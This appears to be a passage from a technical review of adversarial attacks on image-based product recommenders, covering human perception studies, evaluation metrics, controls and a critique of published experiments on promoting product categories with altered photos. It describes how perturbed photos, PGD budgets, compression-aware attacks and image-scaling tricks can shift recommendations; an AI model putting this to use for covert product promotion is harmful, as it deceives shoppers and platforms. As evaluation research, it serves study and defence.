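Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, 2019) studied how well image metrics predict what people see in adversarial images. They cropped 12 photos to 299 × 299 pixels and altered each with six attacks at five strengths, which gave 360 images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 untrained viewers, screened for eyesight and colour vision, rated the damage to each image from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The original was always on the left and the altered version on the right, and the viewers knew this.

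| Measure | Rank correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| $L_2$ | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| $L_0$ | 0.915 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.645 |

The researchers concluded that Lp distances are unsuitable for measuring visible change. Their data support this for $L_\infty$, the distance that a budget limits, but $L_2$ ranked the images slightly better than SSIM did. They did not test LPIPS.

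Fazlija and colleagues found far weaker correlations when they compared 15 metrics, including LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR, with people's ratings of single photos. TOPIQ, the most consistent metric, had a correlation of 0.46 for one attack but near zero for three others, and no metric correlated well with the ratings across all six attacks.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain most of the gap. Fezza and colleagues chose strengths that ran from invisible to very annoying, and almost any metric can rank images across a range that wide. Their viewers also compared each image with its original, as the metrics do. Fazlija and colleagues' viewers had no original and could judge only whether a photo looked odd, and the correlations were calculated separately for each attack. A metric used to show that a small perturbation is invisible must work within a narrow range of faint changes, and a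 correlation of 0.97 over the full range is weak evidence that it does. Fezza and colleagues' viewers also knew which image was altered, so their answers can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate or d′.

### Unnoticed is different from without effect

Perturbations can also affect what people think a picture shows. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photos for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random patterns to cut off further processing. Participants had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The researchers computed each perturbation to make a group of neural networks classify the photo as the other label, and deliberately made it large enough to notice (ε = 32).

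Noise of any kind might make a glimpsed photo harder to recognise, so some photos carried the same perturbation upside down. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. A later analysis of this experiment put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (a 95% interval). In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat or dog for an aeroplane, and more than half the time they chose the one that the perturbation favoured. The experiment measured recognition at a glance and can't support a claim that the changes were invisible, since they were visible by design.

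Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. In their most telling experiment, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photo. For example, the researchers pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the photo showed neither. They asked which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and which looked more like a truck in others. Both versions had the same budget, and the right answer depended on the question, so always picking the noisier photo would not have helped.

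At ε = 2, people chose the predicted photo on 52% of trials, and the effect grew with the budget. A neural network that was not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%. By the formula above, telling 52% from 50% takes about 3,900 independent trials. Each participant answered 96 questions, not counting attention checks. If the four budgets were equally common, the researchers had about 9,300 answers at ε = 2.

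These results call for caution. People may have interpreted the odd question "Which of these omelettes looks more like a cat?" in different ways, and earlier work on more obvious adversarial images gave mixed results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could anticipate the labels machines give such images, but *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. Veerabadran and colleagues partly address this problem by asking both questions about the same pair.

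The participants never said whether they could see any noise. Some may have taken it for an ordinary flaw in the image and others may not have noticed it, but their choices still leaned the predicted way. So even if nobody in a detection study reports a change, the change could still have a small influence on choices. The result is also evidence against calling ε = 2 strictly invisible, because the answers would have split evenly if the two versions had looked exactly the same to everyone.

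Testing whether an altered product photo changes what people buy takes a separate experiment. The simplest is a choice task like the ones in *Visual Persuasion* (2026), where 154 people each made 30 to 40 choices between versions of images, including originals and edited ones. A click test in a real shop is closer to actual buying, but the product must stay in the same position in the list. Otherwise, any extra clicks may come only from the recommender moving it up. Click tests also have to be large because clicks are rare. To detect a rise from 2% to 2.2% with the same error rates as before, a shop would need about 64,000 independent views of each version.

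## Measuring how far the recommendations move

An attack can raise an item's score substantially without putting the item on any more recommendation lists. The seller gains only when the item appears on more lists, and some published measures of an attack's effect reflect that gain much more closely than others.

### Scores, ranks and hits

Prediction shift is the average change in an item's score. If $p_{u,i}$ is the score of item $i$ for user $u$ before the attack, $p'_{u,i}$ is the score afterwards and $U$ is the set of users, then

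$$\Delta p_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\left(p'_{u,i} - p_{u,i}\right)$$

Rank change is the number of places the item climbs, again averaged over users. The hit rate, HR@N, is the share of users who have the item in their top N:

$$\mathrm{HR}_i@N = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} H_{u,i}@N$$

Here $H_{u,i}@N$ is 1 if the item is in the user's top N and 0 otherwise. The effect of an attack is the hit rate after it minus the hit rate before. Many papers also use "hit rate" for an accuracy measure, the share of users whose top N contains a product they chose. That measure doesn't show whether the attacked item gained.

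The table shows two hypothetical attacks on a sandal photo, each with three users. To enter a top-5 list, the sandal must rank above the item in fifth place.

| Attack | User | Score of the fifth item | Sandal's score | Sandal's rank | Enters the top 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rise | 1 | 9.0 | 5.0 → 7.0 | 60 → 20 | No |
| Large rise | 2 | 8.0 | 4.0 → 6.0 | 90 → 35 | No |
| Large rise | 3 | 8.5 | 6.0 → 8.0 | 30 → 8 | No |
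| Small rise | 1 | 9.0 | 8.9 → 9.1 | 6 → 5 | Yes |
| Small rise | 2 | 8.0 | 7.9 → 8.1 | 6 → 5 | Yes |
| Small rise | 3 | 8.5 | 6.0 → 6.2 | 30 → 28 | No |

The large rise has a prediction shift of 2.0 and an average climb of 39 places, but all three top-5 lists stay the same, so HR@5 stays at 0. The small rise has a prediction shift of 0.2 and an average climb of just over one place, but it raises HR@5 from 0 to 0.67.

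In real results, the average change in score can be a poor guide to HR@5. AlexRank, the simplest recommender that Liu and Larson tested, scores a product by how close its photo's features are to those of products the user has already chosen. On Amazon men's clothing, the insider's attack raised the scores of new items by an average of 16.13 and the expert's by 15.94, but HR@5 reached 0.83 with the insider's attack and only 0.004 with the expert's. With VBPR on Tradesy, the insider's attack lowered the average score by 0.79 but raised HR@5 from 0.002 to 0.078. That can happen if scores rise steeply for a minority of users and fall for the rest.

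Prediction shifts are comparable only within one recommender and one dataset because scores have no common unit. Multiplying every score by ten would make the shift ten times larger without changing any recommendation list. Rank change is measured in places, but it counts a climb from 50,000th to 49,000th the same as a climb from 1,001st to first. The change in hit rate is the best single measure of whether an attack works.

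A small rise in hit rate can still affect many users. Liu and Larson's Amazon data had 34,244 users, so a rise of 0.01 in HR@5 puts an item in about 340 more top-5 lists. This assumes that the visual recommender considers the item for every user, as it did in their experiment. If an earlier stage of a real platform passed the item to the recommender for only one user in ten, the gain would be about 34 lists.

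N, the number of top recommendations measured, should match the number of items shoppers see. Anelli and colleagues used the top 20 and top 50 because Amazon showed 26 fashion items on a phone and 48 on a desktop.

### Measures for a whole category

Anelli and colleagues' imagined competitor wanted to promote all sandals, so they counted places on lists. For one user, the category hit ratio is

$$\mathrm{CHR}_u@K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{chit}(u,k)$$

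where $\mathrm{chit}(u,k)$ is 1 if the item in place $k$ belongs to the attacked category and 0 otherwise. The final figure is the average over users. The extractor's own labels define the category, so researchers need to fix its membership using the original photos, since a successful attack changes the labels.

By this definition CHR can't exceed 1, but the paper reports higher values. For VBPR with an unprotected extractor, PGD with a budget of 8 raises it from 0.64 to 1.57 for the top 20 and from 1.49 to 3.73 for the top 50. The figures grow with the length of the list, so they are probably the average number of sandals per list. If so, sandals filled 3.2% of the top 20 places before the attack (0.64/20) and 7.9% afterwards (1.57/20).

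CHR counts a sandal in first place the same as one in twentieth. Anelli and colleagues therefore introduced the normalised category discounted cumulative gain (nCDCG), which gives higher places more weight. Their full definition lets an item's value depend on its score for the user. If every item in the category counts equally, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{nCDCG}_u@K = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{chit}(u,k)/\log_2(1+k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{\min(K,n)} 1/\log_2(1+k)}$$

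where $n$ is the number of items in the category. The bottom line is the score of an ideal list with nothing but sandals at the top. In a top-5 list with one sandal, CHR is 0.2 wherever the sandal stands. If the category has at least five items, nCDCG is 0.34 with the sandal in first place and 0.13 with it in fifth.

Neither measure shows how the gain is divided among sellers. CHR is the same whether one sandal appears on every list or each list includes one of fifty different sandals, so supporting a claim about a single seller's product requires hit rates for individual items.

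### Feature loss

Feature loss measures what goes into the recommender instead of what comes out. For a photo with $m$ features,

$$\mathrm{FL} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(f_j - f'_j\right)^2$$

where $f_j$ and $f'_j$ are feature $j$ before and after the change. It's cheap to compute because it needs only the extractor, and Anelli and colleagues found that recommendations tended to change more when feature loss was larger.

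Feature loss ignores the direction of the change. Suppose a user's score for a product is its first feature minus its second. If the attack raises both features by 3, feature loss is 9 but the score doesn't change. If it raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1, feature loss is only 1 but the score rises by 2. Feature loss also depends on the scale of the extractor's numbers, so values from two extractors aren't comparable.

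### Controls

If an altered photo does better than the original, the calculated perturbation may be the cause, but any noise might have had the same effect. Researchers can test this by adding random noise to the same photos, with the same limit ε on the change to each pixel value. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε is too weak for a fair comparison with FGSM, because its root-mean-square size is only 58% of ε, while FGSM changes nearly every value by the full ε. A fairer test keeps the size of each FGSM change and picks its sign at random.

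Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) used a similar control in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. After an FGSM attack with a budget of 1, a photo classifier was right 23% of the time, and JPEG compression raised this to 48%. When the researchers instead shuffled JPEG's pixel changes within each photo and added them to the attacked photo, accuracy fell to 7%. The recovery therefore came from the pattern of JPEG's changes, since shuffled changes of the same size lowered accuracy.

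The original photo must go through the same resizing, saving and feature extraction as the altered one. Comparing a compressed altered photo with an uncompressed original would count the effects of compression as effects of the attack. *MissClick* (2026), a paper on models that find where to click in a screenshot, reports that JPEG compression alone, at quality 75, cut one model's accuracy on unaltered images from 84.2% to 79.3%.

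Confidence intervals should reflect the number of items as well as the number of users. An experiment that alters one sandal photo and ranks it for 34,244 users has tested only one photo. Liu and Larson altered the photos of 1,000 new items and compared each item with itself before and after the attack. With so many items, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. The expert's attack on AlexRank lowered HR@5 on Tradesy from 0.0003 to 0.0002, which was significant at the 1% level but amounts to only about three users per item. A 95% interval would show that the change is real but too small to matter much.

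As with visibility, an average can hide a few extreme cases. The average HR@5 over 100 altered items rises by 0.01 whether one item goes from nobody's top 5 to everybody's or each item enters the top 5 of an additional 1% of users, so the median and the spread over items are worth reporting too.

### Swapping the photo or retraining the model

An experimenter can alter a photo after the recommender has finished training, or retrain the recommender with the altered photo in its data. Liu and Larson added their new items only after training. The recommender's parameters were the same before and after the attack, so any difference in rank came from the photo. This corresponds to a seller uploading a photo between two updates of the model.

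Anelli and colleagues retrained their recommender on the altered photos. This is realistic, since real platforms retrain too, but two training runs can produce different lists even from identical data because training starts from random numbers and processes the data in random order. Both depend on a setting called the seed.

In *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023), Betello, Siciliano and colleagues trained two recommenders twice each on four datasets of film ratings and visits to places, changing only the random seed. Accuracy mostly differed by less than 1%, but the top-20 lists differed much more. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either, ranged from 0.08 to 0.57, or roughly 3 to 14 shared items out of 20. The seed can also have a larger effect on accuracy. One recommender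 in *Performance Comparison of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms based on GNNs* (2023) scored from 0.159 to 0.250 on an accuracy measure, depending on the seed.

Using the same seed for both runs doesn't solve the problem. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022), Oh, Ustun and colleagues removed all randomness from training and then changed a single user action in the training data. All users' recommendation lists changed drastically, though the share of tests in which the right item made the top 10 changed by at most 0.003. An altered photo might reshuffle lists in the same way without favouring its own item.

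These studies tested recommenders that predict a user's next action and don't use photos. A category's share is also an average over thousands of users, so it should vary less than any one list. Still, some of Anelli and colleagues' results look like training noise. With an extractor trained to resist attacks, the sandals filled an average of 0.30 places in VBPR's top 20 before the attack and between 0.59 and 0.67 after each of five attacks. The strongest attack's feature loss was about 85 times the weakest's (2.80 against 0.03), yet the sandals gained about as much from both.

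The recommender's overall accuracy supports the same conclusion. The model trained on clean photos placed 1.93% of held-out purchases in its top 20, compared with 1.29% and 1.24% for the two attacked models with published figures. Slightly altered sandal photos would be unlikely to reduce accuracy across all products by a third. The clean model was more likely an unusual run, and training a second one would have helped to test this.

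In a sound retraining experiment, researchers train several models on clean photos and several on altered ones, then check whether the difference between the groups is large compared with the variation within each. If results from single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about $1.4s$. With five runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is only about $0.63s$. As a further control, researchers can retrain on photos with random noise to measure how much any small change to the data changes the recommendation lists.

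Recent papers on other recommenders show ways to account for variation between training runs. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) compares two methods over seven seeds and reports an average difference of 0.011 in the share of right items in the top 10, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.019. One method's results varied by 0.020 between seeds, so comparing a single run of each could easily have been misleading. *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner* (2026) retrains a recommender three more times and reports how many of the four runs show a clear gain.

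### What the shopper sees and what the recommender receives

A platform rarely uses an uploaded photo as it is. It may save the photo as a JPEG, make a thumbnail for search results and keep a larger copy for zooming. For the recommender, it shrinks or crops the photo to the size the extractor expects, such as 224 × 224 pixels. The shopper and the recommender may therefore receive different versions of the same photo. To test whether a change is invisible and still shifts recommendations, researchers should judge visibility on the copies that shoppers see and measure the shift using the copy that the extractor gets.

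Shrinking an image weakens some perturbations more than others, depending on their pattern. Suppose a platform shrinks an 896-pixel photo to 224 pixels by averaging 4 × 4 blocks. If each pixel in a block has moved up or down by 8 levels at random, averaging typically reduces the change to 2 levels. If all 16 pixels have moved in the same direction, the change stays at 8, but the coarser grain may be easier to see when a shopper zooms in.

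Some resizing methods read only a few of the original pixels. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes images that look like one picture at full size and turn into another when shrunk. If the program reads one pixel in 16, someone could leave 94% of the upload untouched and still change every pixel the extractor receives. According to *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), the default settings of two popular libraries, TensorFlow and OpenCV, allowed such attacks. Anti-aliasing, which blends neighbouring pixels before shrinking, helps prevent them.

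The best measurements of the effects of compression and cropping come from studies of image classifiers. Dziugaite and colleagues' classifier labelled 58% of clean photos correctly. The table shows its accuracy after FGSM attacks, with and without JPEG compression at quality 75.

| Budget ε | Correct after the attack | Correct after the attack and JPEG | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
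| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

JPEG compression undid most of the damage at a budget of 1 but much less at 5, which is close to the budgets of 4 and 8 in Anelli and colleagues' experiments. Lighter compression probably undoes less. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly weakened attacks with budgets from 2 to 8, but the detectors still misclassified most altered images.

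The effect of cropping and resizing depends on how they are done. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, cut 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from each photo, enlarged them and averaged the classifier's predictions. With this method, the classifier labelled 40% to 60% of the attacked photos correctly, out of a possible 76%. Without the crops, most attacks had succeeded nearly every time. A platform that makes one fixed crop disturbs the perturbation far less. When *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) restored the ordinary resizing and cropping in front of its target classifiers, their average accuracy on altered photos rose only from 86.2% to 87.8%.

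Attackers can also plan for compression. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tests altered images that steer an AI agent's choices. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the attack succeeded 22.6% of the time, or 41.3% when the researchers had accounted for compression while computing the alteration. Compressing a photo before altering it can also make an attack stronger. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), the FGSM attack cut a classifier's accuracy to 23.4% on ordinary small photos and to 8.5% on photos that had already been compressed. A seller's original is often a JPEG already, so a realistic test would alter that file and then apply the platform's own compression.

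These percentages don't measure how much of a gain in rank would survive compression. Anelli and colleagues avoided the question by saving their altered photos in a lossless format, because they knew that JPEG might weaken the attacks. Their results therefore apply to a platform that passes the altered pixels to the extractor without lossy compression. Liu and Larson tested compression and found that it didn't reliably undo an item's promotion.

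## Experiments that scored both the image and the recommendations

In 2020 and 2021, researchers at the Polytechnic University of Bari ran a series of experiments in which they altered product photos, scored how different the photos looked, and measured the effect on recommendations. Anelli and colleagues' sandal experiment was one of these.

The Bari group built on an earlier demonstration in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (2018), for which Tang, Du and colleagues trained VBPR on data from the image-sharing site Pinterest. They picked one user, an image she had interacted with and three she had not. VBPR ranked her image above the other three before an FGSM attack with ε = 0.007, but not after it. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the attack could change each one by up to about 1.8 levels. The median participant in Sen and colleagues' study noticed FGSM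 noise at about 4 levels, so Tang and colleagues' remark that people can hardly perceive the change is plausible, though they didn't test it.

The example is weak evidence about what a seller could do, because it covers only one user and the attack pushed a relevant image down instead of promoting an unpopular one. Tang and colleagues also altered all four images, while a seller controls only their own photos.

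### A recommender trained to resist feature changes

Tang and colleagues' remedy was Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR), which scores items in nearly the same way as VBPR but trains differently:

$$\min_{\Theta}\,\max_{\Delta}\; L(\Theta) + \lambda\, L'(\Theta, \Delta), \qquad \|\Delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for the recommender's parameters and $L$ for VBPR's usual training error. $L'$ is the error after a change $\Delta_i$ to the features of each image $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L'$. At each step, the training program moves the features a distance ε in the direction that would increase the error most, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on both the original and the changed features.

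In this formula, ε limits the length of a change in the features, so it can't be compared with a limit on pixel changes. Tang and colleagues did not alter pixels during training because that would have required training the extractor too, which is slow and risks overfitting when each user has only a few recorded choices.

On Amazon women's clothing, a feature change of length 0.1 cut VBPR's ranking accuracy by 30.4% and AMR's by 5.3%. On Pinterest, the losses were 11.9% for VBPR and 6.2% for AMR. AMR was also slightly more accurate without an attack. When the recommenders ranked one held-out item among 1,000 on Pinterest, AMR put it in the top 10 for 20.3% of users, compared with 18.3% for VBPR.

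These tests changed the features directly, so they don't show what happens when someone alters a photo. That depends on how far a small pixel change can move the features, and the Bari group's results help show this.

### From socks to sandals

In *TAaMR*, Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020) tried to promote products by altering photos from a rarely recommended category, such as socks, so that a classifier would label them as something more popular, such as running shoes. They tested two attacks, FGSM and PGD, against two recommenders, VBPR and AMR, on two fashion datasets. According to the abstract, recommendation lists changed while people's judgment of the photos stayed the same, but it doesn't mention showing the photos to anyone. The effect on human perception was one of the paper's two research questions, according to the summary in Recohut's *TAaMR*.

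Anelli and colleagues then ran a larger version, which they called Visual Adversarial Recommendation, on three datasets. In each, they chose a category to promote and tried to get its images classified as another category, one that filled roughly three to five times as many places in the recommendations.

| Dataset | Users | Products | Altered category | Intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | 24,379 | 7,371 | Sandals | Running shoe |
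| Amazon Women | 16,668 | 2,981 | Jerseys and T-shirts | Brassiere |
| Tradesy | 6,253 | 1,670 | Suits | Trench coat |

The researchers trained each recommender on clean photos, altered those in the chosen category, then trained a new model with the altered photos. They used FGSM and PGD with budgets of 4 and 8, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The recommenders were VBPR, AMR and a factorization machine (FM), a general-purpose model that accepts image features but isn't designed for them.

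The study also compared three versions of the feature extractor ResNet50. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training, which uses altered photos with their correct labels so that small changes are less likely to mislead the network. One of the adversarially trained versions used a faster method called free adversarial training, which updates the network and the perturbation from the same gradient calculation. Both were trained to resist changes of up to 4 levels. Testing five attacks and a clean baseline with each pairing of the three extractors and three recommenders gives 54 combinations per dataset.

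This design does not show how much a single seller could gain, because the attack altered the images in a whole category. It also provides little evidence about new listings, because the researchers removed products and users with few interactions from the data.

### Rankings with an ordinary extractor

The table shows the results for sandals on Amazon Men. Success is the share of photos that the classifier labelled as running shoes after the attack. The last three columns give CHR@20, which measures how much of the top 20 the attacked category fills.

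| Attack | Success | Feature loss (× 1,000) | FM | VBPR | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.388 |
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 65% | 14.1 | 0.519 | 0.567 | 0.330 |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 87% | 36.3 | 0.509 | 0.605 | 0.305 |
| PGD, ε = 4 | 97% | 36.9 | 0.515 | 1.094 | 0.806 |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 100% | 135.0 | 0.502 | 1.574 | 2.126 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 89% | 20.5 | 0.516 | 0.597 | 0.361 |

The printed CHR values are almost certainly the average number of sandals in each top-20 list. They can't be shares of the list, because some exceed 1. The position-weighted measure nCDCG supports this reading. If sandals are spread evenly through the top 20, nCDCG should be about the same as their share of the list. For VBPR after the stronger PGD attack, nCDCG is 0.078, and the printed CHR of 1.574 divided by 20 is 0.079. Before the attack, the two figures are 0.029 and 0.032. For AMR, the sandals'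 share of the top 20 rose from 1.9% to 10.6%.

PGD with a budget of 8 had a similar effect elsewhere. The category's average number of places in VBPR's top 20 rose from 0.44 to 1.45 on Amazon Women and from 0.41 to 1.70 on Tradesy. In AMR's top 20 on Tradesy, it rose from 0.37 to 1.60.

AMR's training didn't protect it from altered photos. This may be because the photos changed the image features much more than AMR had been trained to tolerate. A feature loss of 0.135, the mean squared change over 2,048 features, corresponds to a total length of about 17 ($\sqrt{0.135 \times 2048}$), and even the weakest attack in the table moved the features by about 5. Tang and colleagues got their best results by training AMR against changes of length 0.1 on Pinterest and 1 on Amazon. The comparison assumes that both groups' features were on the same scale. Merra, Anelli and Di Noia (2023) later wrote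 that AMR works against changes to the features, but that Liu and Larson's altered photos had tested its limits.

FM's recommendations barely changed, but this isn't evidence that a recommender can use photos safely. FM seems to have learned almost nothing useful from the image features, so altering the photos could hardly change its lists. On Amazon Men, it placed only 0.27% of held-out purchases in its top 20, the same share expected from picking 20 of the 7,371 products at random. Anelli and colleagues attribute FM's stability to its software, which isn't designed for thousands of continuous image features.

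Anelli and colleagues report only one result for each combination and don't mention repeated training runs. The extended set of results the group published later isn't a fully independent repeat, because the success rates and feature losses are identical for the attacks that appear in both sets. On Amazon Men, nearly all the nCDCG values match to four decimal places, so most of those results must come from the same trained models. On Tradesy the nCDCG values differ, so the researchers may have retrained those models or recalculated the measure.

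Even so, chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the large gains from PGD. On Amazon Men, the FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks also involved retraining, and they left VBPR's score within 0.07 of its original 0.635, while PGD with a budget of 8 raised it by 0.94. PGD's gains also appear on other datasets and are usually larger with the larger budget.

AMR on Amazon Women is an exception. The T-shirts had just under one place per list before the attacks and between 1.2 and 1.3 after each of them. FGSM with a budget of 4 changed only 18% of the labels as intended, yet it gained the T-shirts slightly more places than PGD with a budget of 8, which changed all of them, so this result is weak evidence about the attacks.

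A platform that monitors only overall accuracy could easily miss a successful attack. After the stronger PGD attack on Amazon Men, VBPR placed 1.26% of held-out purchases in its top 20, down from 1.27% before the attack.

### Why fooling the classifier was a poor guide

Anelli and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with its confidence setting at zero, so the attack did not need to alter a sandal image any further once "running shoe" narrowly became the top label. VBPR uses the image's features rather than its label, and a sandal image narrowly classified as a running shoe may still have features much like those of other sandals.

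The success rate also stops being informative near 100%. Raising PGD's budget from 4 to 8 increased it only from 97% to 100%, but feature loss rose to 3.7 times its previous value and AMR recommended more than 2.5 times as many sandals.

Anelli and colleagues concluded that feature loss tracks the effect on recommendations better than attack success does. Their published figures support this. Across the 15 combinations of attack and dataset for VBPR with the ordinary extractor, the change in the category's number of places correlates at 0.90 with feature loss and 0.54 with attack success. Much of the correlation comes from the three PGD attacks with a budget of 8, but without them the values are still 0.79 and 0.48.

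Feature loss can still be a very poor guide to how a single attack affects recommendations, because it doesn't measure the direction in which the features move. FGSM with a budget of 8 and PGD with a budget of 4 had almost the same feature loss on Amazon Men (36.3 and 36.9). PGD raised the number of sandals in VBPR's top 20 from 0.64 to 1.09, while FGSM lowered it slightly. PGD recalculates its direction at every step, so it probably moved the sandals' features more consistently towards those of running shoes. FGSM may have moved them just as far in directions unrelated to users' preferences. Measuring how close the altered sandals' features came to the average features of real running shoes would help to test this.

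### LPIPS scores for the same attacks

Anelli and colleagues' first study gave no measure of visible difference beyond the pixel budgets. Their workshop paper at the end of 2020, *Assessing Perceptual and Recommendation Mutation of Adversarially-Poisoned Visual Recommenders*, added LPIPS. Its code page describes the aim as checking the "effect on final users through offline visual metrics", so the researchers computed a score and didn't ask any users. Their later LPIPS results don't include a test with people either.

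The table shows the group's published LPIPS averages for the ordinary extractor alongside the ranking results for VBPR. The researchers reported LPIPS scores multiplied by 100, so the values here are divided by 100 to return them to the usual scale.

| Dataset | Attack | LPIPS | Places in the top 20 before | Places in the top 20 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | FGSM, ε = 8 | 0.017 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
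| Amazon Men | PGD, ε = 8 | 0.007 | 0.64 | 1.57 |
| Amazon Men | Carlini-Wagner | 0.002 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Amazon Women | FGSM, ε = 8 | 0.029 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Amazon Women | PGD, ε = 8 | 0.011 | 0.44 | 1.45 |
| Amazon Women | Carlini-Wagner | 0.003 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

PGD had a much larger effect on rankings than FGSM, and its changes were also less visible as measured by LPIPS. The lower LPIPS score makes sense, since PGD can leave many pixel values short of the limit. The Carlini-Wagner photos had by far the lowest scores but didn't help the category. Only the PGD results therefore support a claim that a change was both invisible and effective, and it would be misleading to combine the Carlini-Wagner attack's LPIPS score with PGD's effect on rankings.

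The Bari researchers wrote that the altered photos had barely perceptible flaws but still disrupted recommendations. Their evidence that the flaws were barely perceptible is weak. They used a version of LPIPS with a fine-tuned VGG network, so their score of 0.007 can't be compared with scores from the standard version. They also didn't publish scores for common changes to the same photos, such as JPEG compression, or the score of the worst-scoring photo.

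A careful viewer might be able to see the PGD changes. Anelli and colleagues say PGD starts from uniform random noise. If that noise filled the whole budget of 8, its root-mean-square size was about 4.6 levels before the first step. The later steps could have reduced it, but probably not by more than half. Sen and colleagues' median participant noticed PGD noise on a photo of a macaw at about 42 dB, or a root-mean-square size of about 2 levels. This comparison is rough, because a photo of a macaw is very different from one of a sandal on a white background. A forced-choice test with the product photos would be much better evidence.

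Attacks on extractors with adversarial training are not always easier to see. On Amazon Men, FGSM with a budget of 8 had an LPIPS score of 0.023 against the extractor with standard adversarial training, about a third higher than against the ordinary one. The researchers suggested that the attack might have needed larger changes to move the few photos it succeeded with, but the budget almost completely fixes the size of an FGSM change. Only the pattern of which pixel values were raised and which were lowered could have differed much, and the new pattern apparently got higher LPIPS scores on men's products. On women's products, the score was lower with the adversarially trained extractor (0.018 against 0.029).

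### Did the hardened extractors fail?

Adversarial training made the classifier much harder to fool. On Amazon Men, PGD with a budget of 8 succeeded on 100% of photos with the ordinary extractor, but on only 24% and 21% with the hardened ones. Feature loss fell from 135 to less than 0.3. Yet the altered products still seemed to gain places in the recommendations. With the hardened extractors, the Carlini-Wagner attack raised the number of places they held in VBPR's top 20 by an average of 69%. Anelli and colleagues concluded that hardening the extractor had not protected the recommender.

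The results for the weakest attacks make that conclusion hard to accept. When the extractor had free adversarial training, FGSM with a budget of 4 gave none of the Amazon Women photos the intended label, and feature loss was about a thousandth of its value with the ordinary extractor. Even so, the number of T-shirts in VBPR's top 20 rose from 0.34 to 0.61. With the ordinary extractor, the same attack lowered the number slightly. It would be very strange if an attack became more effective after losing almost all its influence on the features.

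The number of sandals in VBPR's lists likewise roughly doubled after every attack on the standard hardened extractor. One unusual training run on clean photos could explain that, but the overall figures for Amazon Men point to a wider problem. In the next table, accuracy is the share of held-out purchases that appeared in the top 20, and variety is the number of different products in anyone's top 20.

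| Recommender and extractor | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: PGD, ε = 8 | Accuracy: Carlini-Wagner | Variety: clean | Variety: PGD, ε = 8 | Variety: Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, ordinary | 1.27% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 1,954 | 1,951 | 1,925 |
| VBPR, adversarial training | 1.93% | 1.29% | 1.24% | 1,826 | 1,990 | 1,956 |
| VBPR, free adversarial training | 2.36% | 1.29% | 1.23% | 1,184 | 1,900 | 1,992 |
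| AMR, ordinary | 3.30% | 3.16% | 3.33% | 1,586 | 1,716 | 1,488 |
| AMR, adversarial training | 3.12% | 3.32% | 3.27% | 224 | 1,496 | 1,429 |
| AMR, free adversarial training | 3.17% | 3.31% | 3.25% | 402 | 1,420 | 1,425 |

The results for all four models trained on clean photos with a hardened extractor look anomalous. The two VBPR models among them are much more accurate than every other VBPR model in the table. The two AMR models recommend only 224 and 402 different products, while every other AMR model recommends more than 1,400. After an attack, the models with hardened extractors have results close to those of the models with the ordinary extractor.

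Altered sandals are unlikely to have caused this. FM's lists were close to random, so the share of sandals in those lists (2.4%) is a rough estimate of the share in the catalogue. Slightly changing the features of about one product in 40 shouldn't make AMR recommend six times as many different products. The random seed is also a poor explanation, because all four models gave odd results. It seems more likely that the clean and attacked runs differed in some other way, perhaps in a training setting or in how the researchers prepared the features of the unaltered products, but the published results don't show which.

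If the clean models are a bad baseline, the apparent effect could go in either direction, and the results include both. With AMR and the standard hardened extractor, the number of sandals fell from 0.49 to between 0.43 and 0.44 after each of the five attacks. The group's extended results include 12 combinations of dataset, hardened extractor and either VBPR or AMR. In nine, the category's number of places rose after all three attacks, and in the other three it fell after all three, so the baseline seems to matter more than the choice of attack.

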